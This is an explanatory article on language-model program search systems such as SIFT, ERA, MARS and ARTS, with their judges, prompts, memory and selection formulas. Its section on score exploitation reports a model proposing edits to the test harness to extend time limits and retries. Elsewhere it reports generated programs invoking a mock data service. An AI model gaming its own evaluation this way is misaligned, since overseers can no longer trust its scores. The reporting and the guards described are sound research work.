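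Here, writing a patch costs about 12 cents, but testing the patched agent on 50 programming tasks from the Polyglot benchmark costs $6 and takes 2.6 hours of processor time when OpenAI's o3-mini does the coding. A separate model, the judge, compares a new agent's code with an earlier agent's and picks the better one. Its prompt contains no benchmark tasks or results. Each comparison costs 4.4 cents, and a new agent is compared with at most ten of the strongest agents so far, so judging it costs up to 44 cents, about a fourteenth of the price of the benchmark run.

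SIFT turns these wins and losses into one ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each agent i has a strength θ_i, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j)

Suppose A beats B in three comparisons out of four, and B beats C in two out of three. Strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly, and they imply that A would beat C six times out of seven, though the judge has never compared the two. SIFT refits the strengths after every round of judging. It also adds a small pseudo-count to the record, because otherwise an agent that had won all of its few comparisons would get an infinite strength.

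The search then picks the next agent to patch at random, with probability

P(i) ∝ exp(−α r_b(i) − β r_a(i) − η log(1 + v_i))

where r_b is the agent's rank by judged strength, r_a its rank by benchmark accuracy (1 is the best in both), and v_i the number of times the search has already patched it. The constants α, β and η set the weight of each part. If α is 1, each place lost in the judge's ranking cuts an agent's chance by a factor of about 2.7.

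A new agent first tries four easy tasks, which filters out broken patches. If it passes, it joins a queue for the 50-task run, with the best-ranked agents at the front. Until the result arrives, the search uses the parent's accuracy as the new agent's score, so it can build on the agent without waiting.

#### Results

Fu and colleagues tested the final agents on all 225 Polyglot tasks. With o3-mini as the coding model, the starting agent solved 14.2%. An earlier self-improvement system, the Darwin-Gödel Machine, solved 30.7%. SIFT solved 29.8% without a judge, 31.6% with the small model gpt-5-mini as judge, and 35.1% with the stronger gpt-5.4. Three further runs solved between 32.0% and 35.6%.

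The results with the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B were less striking. SIFT scored 31.1% or 32.0%, depending on the judge, and the best competing method scored 30.5%, a gap of a few tasks out of 225. The reduction in computing was clearer, with the 31.1% run using 224 processor hours and the competing method 347. That SIFT run took 6.7 hours and cost $34, including $4 for the judge. Most of SIFT's speed came from running patches and tests in parallel. The judge added a smaller gain by letting the search continue from untested agents.

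The judge was most useful for choosing the winner. Fu and colleagues used 50 of TerminalBench's 89 long command-line tasks during the search, then ran each selected agent three times on all 89.

| Agent | Tasks solved in the search (of 50) | Average on the full set (of 89) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 | 26.0 |
| Judge's first choice | 18 | 32.7 |
| Highest search score, judge on | 19 | 25.0 |
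| Highest search score, judge off | 19 | 26.0 |

The agents with the highest search scores turned out no better than the one the search started from, partly because the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. But in the judge-guided run, the top-scoring agent also had a new checking step that was switched off by default and a rewritten command tool that lost its state between calls. The judge found both by reading the code, and wrote that the checker "likely does nothing on default runs".

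Across 20 fully tested agents, the judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the full benchmark, where 1 is perfect agreement. A weaker judge, gpt-5, had a correlation of 0.71 but was no better than chance at ordering its own top five, which the stronger judge ordered perfectly. In the Polyglot search with the Qwen model, the correlation was 0.68 when the judge received complete files but 0.40 when it received only the list of changes.

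This is good evidence that a model can rank programs usefully, but it comes from one search per condition on TerminalBench, and the judge was a stronger model than the coding model. Giving each agent a single strength score also hides trade-offs, such as a patch that helps with long debugging sessions but hurts simple repairs.

### Score exploitation and its guards

A program exploits its score when it gains points through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Machine-learning researchers usually call this reward hacking. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because selection will favour any rewrite that happens to gain points this way.

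During SIFT's Polyglot searches, the model that diagnosed failures sometimes proposed patches to the test harness, the code that runs and grades the agents. Some of these patches extended time limits or allowed more retries, which would raise an agent's score without improving the agent. Fu and colleagues blocked them by restricting which files a patch could alter and rejecting any patch that touched the harness, and no such patch reached the final experiments. They consider a sandbox and an explicit list of editable files the minimum for such experiments.

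ERA's candidates don't edit their own scoring code, but they could still exploit a badly chosen metric. Referee 5 raised reward hacking and was concerned that the paper didn't discuss risks. The authors told Referee 3 that they had added a limitations section covering it, but the published paper's discussion has no such section.

Hidden tests are the simplest guard against code that scores well without solving the problem. The prompt for the cosmic-string search stated that the output of the model's function would be checked "secretly" against the correct answer. In the spot-instance search, the Berkeley team scored policies on only 30% of the workload records and reported results on the full set. This reduces the risk of tuning a policy to particular records, although the full set includes the 30% used in the search.

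A correctness gate keeps invalid programs from becoming parents. Cheng and colleagues compared three open-source search systems. ShinkaEvolve builds only on correct programs, OpenEvolve has no gate and relies on the score, and GEPA requires a new program to improve on a small batch of tests before it gets the full evaluation. Over 20 combinations of task and model, OpenEvolve produced the best result nine times, ShinkaEvolve eight and GEPA six, counting a tie. This suggests that a gate matters less when incorrect programs already score poorly, but the systems differ in too many other ways to settle whether gates help.

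Reading the code catches things that no score measures. In the genomics task, experts inspected 33 of ERA's programs and found two that did not use the methods the prompts had asked for. One used ComBat instead of a newer method called LIGER, and the switch could not be detected from its score. Reading is practical when programs are short. Cheng and colleagues say they readily understood the winning programs in all their case studies.

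They found that "generated solutions are only as strong as their evaluators", so they recommend robust checks of correctness and a varied set of test workloads, so that a program cannot win by suiting one of them. They also recommend choosing carefully how much detail the evaluator returns to the model. A bare score gives the model little to act on, but very detailed feedback encourages programs that fit the particular tests. People do much of this work, and the prices quoted for these searches don't include it. *Barbarians at the Gate* reports that researchers spent between a few hours and a few days per problem refining prompts, evaluators and test set-ups.

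## Having the model write the next program

Once the scoring code works, the model's rewrites limit what a search can find, because the selection rule can only choose among programs the model has written. The prompt is the main way to influence those rewrites.

### What goes into an expansion prompt

ERA's short template for Kaggle competitions contains a request for Python code to enter the competition, followed by the competition's name and metric, an example of the required predictions file, and the first few lines of each data file. As in the hospital forecasting example, the prompt also includes the chosen program, its score and its logs.

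Other tasks need more information in the prompt. For batch integration, Aygün and colleagues also gave the model the code for loading the data and for computing the metrics, and the average prompt grew to about 16,200 tokens. Seeing the metric code lets the model aim at exactly what the score measures, but also makes it easier for the model to find flaws in the score.

In the hospital forecasting task, the model returns a forecasting function and a list of settings for it. The scoring code tries every setting and reports how each one did, so a single expansion can test one method with, say, four different amounts of smoothing. The search then doesn't need to call the model separately for each small adjustment.

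The logs matter because many programs fail. In ERA's published search for programs that label land cover in satellite images, nine of the first 20 rewrites got no valid score.

### Whole programs and partial edits

ERA has the model rewrite the whole program on every turn. This is simple, and it lets the model change the data preparation, the method and the settings together. But the model can also break parts that worked, and it uses tokens to copy the parts it leaves alone. ERA's replies averaged between 3,200 and 9,300 tokens, depending on the task, and the copying would become a serious problem for much longer programs.

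MARS, a Google Cloud system for machine-learning tasks, edits parts of a program instead of rewriting all of it (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). One model call writes a plan, a second divides it into modules such as data loading and training, and a third writes and tests each module in turn before joining them with a main script. To change the program later, the model gives the file, the block to replace and the new code, and one reply can edit several files.

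The best programs from MARS averaged 1,104 lines across 6.7 files, compared with 475 lines in a single file when Chen and colleagues turned the modules off. Longer code isn't better in itself, but MARS also did worse without modules on 22 of the simpler competitions in MLE-Bench, a benchmark of 75 Kaggle contests. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from smaller edits and how much from testing each module on its own.

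### Drafting, debugging and improving

ERA uses the same prompt template whether the chosen program is a crude starting script, one that crashed or the best so far. MARS varies the task, having the model draft a program from scratch, improve one that runs or debug one that failed.

In practice, MARS and ERA differ mainly in how they handle crashes. MARS starts debugging immediately and allows up to ten attempts to fix the error. In ERA, a crashed program goes into the tree with the worst rank, and the model sees its error message only if the search later picks that program for rewriting. This becomes unlikely once the tree holds many programs that run, so a promising design can be lost because of a misspelled variable.

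Debugging a failed program immediately takes extra model calls and running time, and some of the designs it rescues will be poor. It is more worthwhile for programs that run for hours and fail near the end than for programs that take a minute, where ERA can simply try again from the parent. The main ablations of MARS (tests that remove one component at a time) cover its modules, memory and search rule, so they don't show how much the separate debugging step contributes.

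### Advice

Aygün and colleagues used 16 Kaggle Playground competitions from 2023, practice contests with thousands of human entrants, to test advice. They submitted ERA's results to Kaggle and averaged its percentile on the public leaderboards. The plain version of ERA had only the template.

The second version added standard competition advice to combine several models instead of perfecting one, start with a simple average of their predictions, and try models of different types. It also included a warning that the choice of model sometimes matters more than constructing new input variables.

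For the third version, Aygün and colleagues told the model to replace libraries such as XGBoost with its own code for boosted decision trees. Boosting adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and is a strong standard choice for data in tables.

Both kinds of advice raised the average percentile substantially above that of plain tree search, and a manual check confirmed that the programs followed the advice. They probably help in different ways. The competition advice pushes the model toward designs it could have chosen anyway. The boosted-tree instruction gives the search new code to change, because the search can adjust only the library's settings when a program calls XGBoost but can change how the algorithm works when the program contains it.

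The reported error bars measure variation between competitions, so they don't show whether a second search with the same advice would gain as much. Advice can also encourage bad practices. The competition advice recommends looking for "potential leaks" in the data, meaning accidental clues to the answer. Exploiting leaks can win a contest, but a scientist wouldn't want a program that depends on them.

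People can also add advice between searches. In the general forecasting task with 97 datasets, ERA's first search reached an error of 0.82, where a simple seasonal baseline scores 1. The researchers then advised the model to use a library of public holidays and let each program carry ten preset configurations instead of eight, and the error fell to 0.77. Because they made both changes at once, it is unknown how much of this drop came from the holiday advice. A final search of 500 programs reduced the error to 0.734.

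### Putting research ideas into the prompt

For scientific tasks, Aygün and colleagues mostly replaced general advice with specific methods to implement, which they took from published papers, rival teams' descriptions and AI tools that search the literature.

For batch integration, they chose nine methods from the public benchmark and gave each paper to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote a very short description of the method and a list of steps. They told it not to name the algorithm, perhaps so that the coding model would work from the description instead of copying a known implementation. The summary of BBKNN, for example, has four steps. The program finds each cell's most similar cells within each batch, then merges these lists into one graph.

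ERA's version beat the published one for eight of the nine methods. Its best version, of BBKNN, scored 14% higher than ComBat, the top published method. ERA had also beaten the leaderboard using a method much like ComBat with no research idea in the prompt, so the ideas don't account for all of the gain.

Aygün and colleagues tested whether ERA's gains came only from tuning the published methods' settings. They tuned those settings automatically, and ERA's programs still did better. But they ran only five trials per setting, so a method with four settings got 20 trials, while each ERA search tried 500 programs.

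The forecasting experiment used even less text. Teams that submit hospital forecasts to the CDC project also file a short description of their method, and the researchers turned these into instructions by putting "Use a" or "Use an" in front of them. One described a standard time-series model in three sentences. The programs ERA wrote from these descriptions beat the original team's forecasts in six cases out of eight. In the two cases they lost, the original teams had used outside data that ERA didn't have.

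Ideas from AI tools did less well. The researchers asked Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, for ten "highly novel and creative ideas", and also used AI co-scientist, Google's system for generating research hypotheses. They filtered the proposals by hand before ERA implemented them. Four of the nine Deep Research ideas for batch integration beat every published method on the leaderboard, but only one of the 12 from AI co-scientist did.

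Part of the trouble may be that the model doesn't fully implement complicated ideas. Experts who read the forecasting programs found that none of the four based on AI co-scientist fully followed its proposal. All four used LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, instead of more elaborate designs. Three programs based on Deep Research ideas invented data that the idea required but the task didn't supply. One of these, meant to use wastewater measurements, called a mock data service. The experts still marked all three as following the instructions.

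### Merging pairs of methods

ERA's version of BBKNN scored well partly because the model had combined two methods without being told to. At program 429 of the search, it added ComBat, which corrects overall differences between batches, before the step that looks for similar cells. Aygün and colleagues then edited both their own program and the published BBKNN code by hand, and found that the ComBat step was critical to improving both. Because the edits isolated a single change, they are good evidence of where one gain came from.

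They went on to merge methods systematically. They started with 11 searches, covering the nine published methods, a newer method called TabVI that had no public code, and the search without a research idea. These give 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs. For each pair, the experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers took the best program from each of the two searches.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that also writes ERA's code, compared the two programs and explained how their main principles differed.
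3. ERA ran a new search of 500 programs with this explanation in the prompt and an instruction, in capital letters, to build a "truly wonderful" hybrid that scored higher than either.

The new search works from a description of both designs and writes new code, so this method, unlike crossover in genetic programming, can combine programs whose code wouldn't fit together. The 55 merged searches took about seven hours each, or about 385 hours in total, and produced 27,500 programs.

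Of the 55 merged methods, 24 beat both parents, 22 beat one and nine beat neither. If a merged program were just a third draw from the same pool as its parents, it would beat both a third of the time, or in about 18 pairs, and beat neither equally often. Merging therefore produced only about six more programs that beat both parents than chance would, and half as many that beat neither. The 55 results are also not fully independent, because each parent appears in ten pairs.

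A comparison with the published leaderboard gives a similar picture.

| Source of the idea | Methods tried | Beat every published method | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 11 searches | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Merged pairs | 55 | 29 | 53% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 | 8% |

Most of the 40 winning methods came from merging, mainly because most of the attempts did. The comparison with parents covers only metrics that all three programs computed, while the leaderboard gives a zero for each failure. This may explain some of the difference between the two comparisons.

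Merging helped more in hospital forecasting. Of 26 hybrids, 11 beat both parents, and ten beat the CDC project's combined forecast. Only one of the eight unmerged replicas beat that forecast. The best hybrid joined a model of how the disease spreads to a simple model of past seasonal patterns. It had an error of 11.63, against 12.85 for the combined forecast and 14.39 for ERA without a research idea. That test covered only three weekly rounds of forecasts in April 2025.

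The experiments suggest that much of ERA's gain comes from good published ideas, which the search implements and tests thoroughly. They don't show how much merging adds beyond the benefit of searching longer. Each merged search began with a summary of the best programs from two finished searches, so it built on 1,000 earlier programs. A fairer test would use only the better of the two searches, starting from a summary of its best code and generating another 500 programs. Aygün and colleagues report no such control.

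Different ideas in the prompt led to different programs. In the preprint, Aygün and colleagues used a text-embedding model to turn each program into a list of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. Programs from repeat searches with the same idea had an average similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for all other pairs. The gap is small but far larger than chance would explain.

### What the model sees of the rest of the tree

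Within a single search, ERA's prompts include only the parent program from the tree. If ten rewrites of a program have failed for the same reason, the eleventh prompt doesn't include that information. In ERA's search for a better integration routine, 15 of the first 60 programs got the same score. The model may have repeated a mistake, or many rewrites may have left the answers unchanged. Keeping branches separate also keeps prompts short and prevents a misleading idea in one branch from spreading to the others.

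Other systems share more information from earlier attempts. AIDE adds a summary of past attempts to its prompts, and ReMCTS, a search method for code evaluated with tests, keeps a memory of failures. MARS shares lessons across the whole search tree.

#### Lessons in MARS

A new program usually differs from the old one in several ways, so a better score doesn't show which change helped. MARS tries to work this out after each run. One model call extracts findings from the logs, and another compares the program with the best earlier one and writes a lesson that identifies the change responsible, its effect and a general rule. When a program crashes, a separate call uses the faulty code, the error and the fix to write a lesson on avoiding similar errors.

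Another model call discards lessons that repeat earlier ones. The 30 most recent go into later prompts, and the model must cite any it uses. According to Chen and colleagues, 65.8% of programs used at least one lesson, and of the lessons the model used on improving programs, 63% came from a different branch. ERA could not have shared these lessons between branches, because it passes information only from parent to child.

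MARS performed drastically worse on the 22 competitions without its memory. It also did consistently worse when it wrote lessons from the logs alone, without comparing programs. But memory makes prompts longer, and Chen and colleagues say this is why a 24-hour run cost $60.50, compared with $39 for a rival system, AIRA-dojo.

The evidence that the lessons are correct is weaker. Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Sonnet checked 3,611 of them and judged that 88% gave the right cause for a change in score. Chen and colleagues read 20 and agreed with 90%. Both checks relied on reading, and a plausible explanation can still be wrong. A stronger test would undo the change given as the cause in a lesson and run the program again, as Aygün and colleagues did with BBKNN.

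#### Memory across problems in Empirical-MCTS

*Empirical-MCTS* keeps its memory from one problem to the next. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested it on mathematics and abstract puzzles, so its results bear only indirectly on improving code. After each expansion, a model compares the new answer with its parent, scores both, records what it has learned and rewrites the system prompt (the standing instructions) for the next expansion. During one set of hard mathematics problems, the instructions began as general reminders to check calculations and became a specific check for certain geometry proofs.

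A second model call maintains a library of lessons by adding, correcting, merging and deleting entries. For each new problem, the search retrieves five lessons from problems of the same type. This substitutes for AlphaZero's training loop and takes less compute because the language model's parameters never change.

Lu and colleagues removed these parts in turn, using the open model gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. The table gives accuracy after eight rounds of search.

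| Version | Accuracy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 76.7% | 23 |
| Memory, but fixed instructions | 66.7% | 20 |
| No memory, fixed instructions | 63.3% | 19 |
| No memory, no comparison with the parent | 56.7% | 17 |
| Repeated sampling, no search | 56.7% | 17 |

Rewriting the instructions accounts for three problems and the memory for one. With only 30 problems, a difference of one could easily be luck. The bottom two rows are more informative, because tree search without comparisons or memory did no better than asking the model repeatedly.

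Lu and colleagues warn that a model may store "hallucinated wisdom" when it can't judge answers reliably, and that later searches would build on these false lessons. The risk is greater in their setting, where the model grades its own answers, than in program search, where a measured score can show that a new version is better. Even with a measured score, the model may attribute the improvement to the wrong change.

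## Choosing which program to build on

The search has to choose which program to put in the prompt. On slow tasks the budget may allow only a few hundred rewrites, so each poor choice matters. ERA uses a single formula to choose the program.

### ERA's rule, line by line

Let |T| be the number of programs in the tree, and let V(u) be the visit count of program u, which is the number of times the search has expanded u or any of its descendants, plus one for u's creation. Aygün and colleagues' published algorithm has six steps.

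1. The tree starts with the root script alone, with a visit count of 1.
2. On each turn, the software adds up the visit counts of all programs to get N.
3. It computes the following number for every program u and picks the program with the highest:

   RankScore(u) + c × (1/|T|) × √N / (1 + V(u))

4. The model rewrites that program, and the scoring code runs and scores the result.
5. The new program joins the tree with a visit count of 1, and the count of every ancestor, from the parent up to the root, rises by 1.
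6. When the turns run out, the search returns the program with the best task score.

This is AlphaZero's PUCT with a rank score in place of the average value and a uniform prior of 1/|T|. The examples below use c = 1, the value Aygün and colleagues settled on.

In this invented example, higher scores are better. The root R scores 0.60 and has two children, A with 0.70 and B with 0.65. A has one child, C, which scores 0.72. The visit counts add up to N = 8, so the bonus is (1/4) × √8 / (1 + V), or 0.71 / (1 + V).

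| Program | Task score | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.60 | 0 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.72 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.35 |

The search rewrites C. It always rewrites a new best program next, because that program has both the highest possible rank score and the highest possible bonus.

Suppose C's first three rewrites score 0.68, 0.66 and 0.69, and the next four all score below 0.60. The search chooses C all seven times despite these disappointing scores, while C's bonus shrinks from 0.35 to 0.06. The tree now holds 11 programs and N is 36.

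| Program | Task score | Rank score | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.72 | 1 | 8 | 0.061 | 1.061 |
| A | 0.70 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.055 | 0.955 |
| C's third child | 0.69 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.273 | 1.073 |
| C's first child | 0.68 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.273 | 0.973 |

C's third child is now slightly ahead, so the search rewrites it. If that rewrite also fails, the third child's bonus drops and C leads again with 1.053. If the rewrites keep failing, C gets four more attempts before the search tries C's first child.

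Google Research's public repository, *ERA*, includes a reference version of the search, named Flat UCB Tree Search, that expands one program at a time. The selection formula contains no randomness, so workers that start before the next result arrives will all pick the same program. Counting a visit when a job starts, instead of when it ends, would be enough to spread the work.

### How far down the ranking the search can reach

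The example has a general form. What follows is a consequence of the formula and not a finding that Aygün and colleagues report.

The leader has a rank score of 1. Let V be its visit count. A program k places below it has a rank score of 1 − k/(|T| − 1), and if nobody has expanded it yet, its bonus is √N / (2|T|). With c = 1, it overtakes the leader when

k < (|T| − 1)/|T| × √N × (1/2 − 1/(1 + V))

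The bracket is always smaller than 1/2, so the search can reach at most about √N/2 places below the leader, no matter how often the leader has failed. In the example, √N/2 is 3 after the seventh failure, and the exact limit is 2.1. That is just enough to reach C's third child, which is two places below the leader. One turn earlier, the limit was 1.9, which was too low.

The total visit count N depends on the shape of the tree as well as its size. Each new program adds one visit to itself and one to each of its ancestors. If the root has depth 0, then N = number of programs × (average depth + 1). The table shows the effect for a tree of 1,000 programs.

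| Shape of the tree | N | √N/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Every program is a rewrite of the root | 1,999 | 22 |
| Average depth of 9 | 10,000 | 50 |
| Every program is a rewrite of the one before | 500,500 | 354 |

A search that has followed long chains of rewrites considers programs further down the ranking than one that has rewritten the same program many times. The number of programs a search considers grows more slowly than the tree unless the tree keeps getting deeper. At an average depth of 9, the search considers the top 16% of a tree of 100 programs and the top 5% of a tree of 1,000.

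In a large tree, the search also moves among the leading programs instead of trying one of them seven times in a row, as in the small example. With N = 10,000, a single failed rewrite of the leader puts it behind any unexpanded program within 16 places of it.

With c = 1, ERA reaches at most about 35% of the way down its ranking of programs, even in the extreme case where the tree is a single chain. It therefore never rewrites a program from the lower half. It rewrites a crashed program only if most of the others have crashed too, and it soon permanently stops rewriting the starting script if the script's rewrites do better.

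The search keeps a record of every earlier program, but the formula rules most of them out as starting points. This limits the claim by Aygün and colleagues that the flat tree lets the search "seamlessly backtrack and branch" from any earlier program. In the *Peer Review File*, Referee 7 suggested that tree search might be "in some sense" complete, meaning that it would sample every potentially optimal program if it ran forever. If so, that is because the language model might in principle write any program starting from any other.

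The formula also does not account for near-copies. If one successful design produces 50 slight variations that take the top 50 places, a search with a reach of 50 will not build on any other design. Variety has to come from separate searches with different research ideas. A larger c would widen the reach, which is c × √N/2, but the search would use more turns on weaker programs.

### The older flat rule

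Aygün and colleagues liken ERA's rule to Flat-UCB, which Coquelin and Munos proposed in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007) as one way to address a weakness in UCT, the standard form of Monte Carlo tree search.

Coquelin and Munos study a tree in which every node has two branches and each leaf gives a reward between 0 and 1. In their bad case for UCT, one path leads to a reward of 1. At each step along it, the other branch leads to a group of leaves that all give the same reward, which in a tree 20 levels deep is 0.95 at the first step, 0.90 at the second, and so on down. UCT scores a branch by its average result. Until it finds the reward of 1, the right path has a lower average than the first side branch, so UCT spends nearly all its time on the 0.95 leaves. For a version of UCT with a larger exploration bonus, Coquelin and Munos calculate that reaching the best leaf takes at least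 10^156,837 attempts, and ordinary UCT does worse.

Flat-UCB compares the leaves directly, so an unpromising average higher up can't hide a good one. Each leaf gets the score

average reward + √(2 ln(1/β_n) / n), with β_n = β / (2^D × n × (n + 1))

where n is the number of times the method has tried the leaf, D is the depth of the tree and β is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. Coquelin and Munos prove that, with probability at least 1 − β, the total expected reward lost by trying the wrong leaves stays below a fixed limit however long the method runs. The limit can be huge, because it grows with the number of leaves and a tree 20 levels deep has about a million. Flat-UCB learns nothing about one leaf from its neighbours.

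Like Flat-UCB, ERA compares all its candidates directly and avoids UCT's trap, because a program's poor relatives can't lower its rank score. But the proof for Flat-UCB doesn't apply to ERA. Flat-UCB tries the same leaf repeatedly, and its bonus measures how far the leaf's average so far might be from its true value. ERA runs each program once, and the uncertainty is in how good the next rewrite will be. V(u), which counts earlier rewrites of the program and its descendants, is only a rough guide to that. ERA's bonus is a tuned heuristic, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

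### Always the best, or a walk from the root

The simplest alternative is a greedy search, which rewrites the best program every time. Chen and colleagues classify AIDE's search as greedy. Setting c = 0 in ERA's formula gives the greedy rule. In the example above, ERA and a greedy search would make the same first seven choices after C appeared. ERA would then try C's third child, while the greedy search would keep rewriting C until another program beat it.

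Greedy search is efficient when the best program still has room to improve and wasteful when it doesn't. It is also vulnerable to lucky scores. If program C's true quality is 0.69 but it scored 0.72 because of a fortunate random start, greedy search will keep building on C instead of better programs.

Beam search keeps a fixed number of programs at each depth and drops the rest. A (1+λ) evolution strategy makes λ rewrites of one program and then keeps only one program. ERA's published Methods section distinguishes it from both because ERA keeps every program.

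MARS, the Google Cloud system that builds programs from modules, starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest UCT value until it reaches a program that isn't "fully expanded". A working program is fully expanded once it has two children, and a crashed one always is. In the example, a walk from R to A would stop at A, which has been rewritten only once, even though C scores higher. The search would reach C later, and after rewriting it twice could improve on it only through its children.

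MARS starts a completely new draft from the root when the best score has not improved for a set number of working programs, or when the search reaches a program that allows no further changes. The limit of two children per program makes MARS spread its effort across more programs, which suits tasks where each program trains for hours. The limit would work poorly on tasks where most rewrites fail and the tenth attempt on a good program often succeeds.

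MARS also takes running time into account. Chen and colleagues first rescale the metric, so that the worst program so far has G = 0 and the best G = 1, then compute the reward

R = G × (t/L)^(−0.07)

where t is the program's running time and L is the time limit. If two programs have the same score and one takes an hour instead of four, the faster one gets a reward about 10% higher. With a four-hour limit, a one-hour program with G = 0.95 gets 1.05, which beats a four-hour program with G = 1. Of the programs MARS tried, 19.5% improved on the best so far, against 16.1% without the time penalty. A penalty about twice as strong did worse than the default, because the search favoured trivial programs that ran quickly.

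Rescaling keeps the size of each gain, which ERA's ranks discard, but one very bad program can distort the scale. If the errors so far are 0.50, 0.55 and 9.4, the first two programs get G values of 1 and 0.994, so the difference between them barely affects the search. Ranks would put them half the scale apart.

### Populations and islands

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep populations of programs and choose from them partly at random. Romera-Paredes and colleagues divide FunSearch's population into separate groups called islands. For each prompt, FunSearch picks an island and draws programs from it, favouring high scores and, among programs with the same results, shorter code. It adds the resulting program to the same island. At regular intervals, it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from one of the remaining islands.

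A program that scores below the overall best still gets rewritten, because it competes only within its own island. The resets then stop the search from using compute on lines that stay behind. AlphaEvolve combines islands with MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by chosen features and keeps the best of each kind, so a slow but unusual program can survive.

In their reply to Referee 1, the ERA team argued that evolutionary systems "inherently discard historical states", whereas ERA's persistent tree lets it return to earlier programs. This difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because ERA stores its weak programs but, under its own formula, almost never builds on them. Island-based systems do rewrite weak lines of programs, which ERA can do only if the user starts another search. However, resetting an island can destroy a good idea that needed more time, and FunSearch could tolerate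 resets partly because it could generate many samples with little compute.

### Letting a model choose

All these rules select a program by its score, its running time or its place in the record. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, object that a score mixes the quality of an idea with the quality of its implementation. An untuned Transformer may score below a well-tuned LSTM, an older kind of network, and a score-based search will then keep improving the LSTM even if the Transformer would eventually score higher.

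ARTS (Agentic Reasoning for Tree Search) has a reasoning model choose which program to build on. OpenAI's o3 acts as the "scientist", which decides what to try, and Gemini 3 Flash acts as the "executor", which writes the code. The scientist's first few calls are an audit, in which it can read the data, the starting code and the scoring script but can't change anything. After that, each turn of the search has four steps.

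1. The scientist receives a list of all programs with their scores and the hypothesis each one tested. It can open any of them to read the code, the training curves and the output.
2. It picks a parent and writes down several hypotheses to test next, with a probability for each.
3. Separate software draws one hypothesis at random according to those probabilities, because a model asked to draw from its own list tends to take the first item. Deeper in the tree, the scientist has to favour less likely ideas.
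4. The executor implements the hypothesis, starting from the parent's code, and can revise it until it gets a valid score or runs out of actions. The scientist then adds a short note on the result to a shared memory.

ERA also gives a model the logs, but only after the formula has chosen the program. In ARTS the logs can affect the choice, so the search can go back to a program with a very low score if the logs show that the score was low because the program trained for too short a time.

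In a task on classifying harmful brain activity, for example, the score is an error, so lower is better. ARTS's first draft converted the signals to images, trained a standard image network and scored 0.557. Two variations did worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. The scientist read their logs, saw that the error was still falling when training stopped, and concluded that the variations were under-trained. ARTS kept the image approach and eventually reached 0.467. On the same task AIRA, a system that uses Monte Carlo tree search, abandoned the image approach after similar setbacks and switched to hand-made features. Later versions using those features had errors of 4.08 and 9.43.

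This criticism applies to AIRA but not to every score-based rule. The 0.557 program was still better than its two variations, so greedy search would have kept rewriting it, as would ERA's formula in a small tree. The logs matter more when a good idea scores badly the first time, because neither rule would then return to it.

#### The 22-task comparison

Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with AIRA, with the evolutionary system MLEvolve, and with a linear search that always continues from the latest program. They used 22 machine-learning tasks, 12 from MLGym and 10 from MLE-Bench. Each method ran three times per task, with eight hours and one graphics processor per run. ARTS had the best average on 16 tasks, including two where it tied to three decimal places. It came last on three, including one on reading historical Japanese script, where it scored 0.843 against MLEvolve's 0.921.

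Juneja and colleagues combined results across tasks by rescaling the scores so that the starting program gets 0 and the best human result gets 1. They report that ARTS's average score was 15.3% higher than the strongest rival's. The mean of the middle half of the runs, which ignores unusually good and bad ones, was 0.93 for ARTS and 0.87 for MLEvolve, or about 7% higher for ARTS.

Each figure is the best validation score a run found, and the search was optimizing that same score. On the task of predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, all four methods scored between 0.944 and 0.984, while the best human result in the comparison was 0.830. This large gap suggests the searches overfitted the validation data.

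ARTS also differed from the rival methods in more than its selection rule. It used o3 for reasoning, while the rivals used one agent for both ideas and code. When Juneja and colleagues replaced o3 with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, ARTS fell behind the best rival on ten of the 12 MLGym tasks, which suggests that reading logs helps only if the model can diagnose what went wrong.

The way ARTS proposes ideas also accounts for part of the gain. On the brain-activity task, the rescaled score fell from 0.81 to 0.47 without the audit and to 0.51 without the list of hypotheses with probabilities. By hand count, 45% of ARTS's rewrites tried a completely new approach, compared with 3% for AIRA and none for MLEvolve. Juneja and colleagues did not remove ARTS's choice of parent in any of their tests. Letting a formula pick the parent while keeping everything else the same would show how much that choice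 matters.

#### Training the chooser during the search

As the tree grows, its record becomes too long for the model to read. In a second version, ARTS*, Juneja and colleagues deal with this by training the small Qwen model on the search while it runs. The model proposes a group of actions, each consisting of a parent and a hypothesis. The executor carries them all out, and each action earns a reward based on the score of the resulting program:

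| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No valid score | −0.5 |
| Worse than the starting program | −0.2 |
| At least as good as the starting program, but below the 70th percentile of all scores so far | 0 |
| At or above the 70th percentile | 1 |

Training then makes the better-rewarded actions in the group more likely. It changes only a small set of added parameters, and the new programs join the tree before the next group. Because the 70th percentile rises as the search improves, a result that received a reward of 1 early on may receive none later. On three test tasks, the average rescaled score was 1.03 with this reward and 0.29 with the best alternative.

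ARTS* brings back a form of AlphaZero's training loop for a single task. The small amount of data matters less here, because Qwen starts with a good deal of knowledge about machine learning and has to learn only which directions work on this problem.

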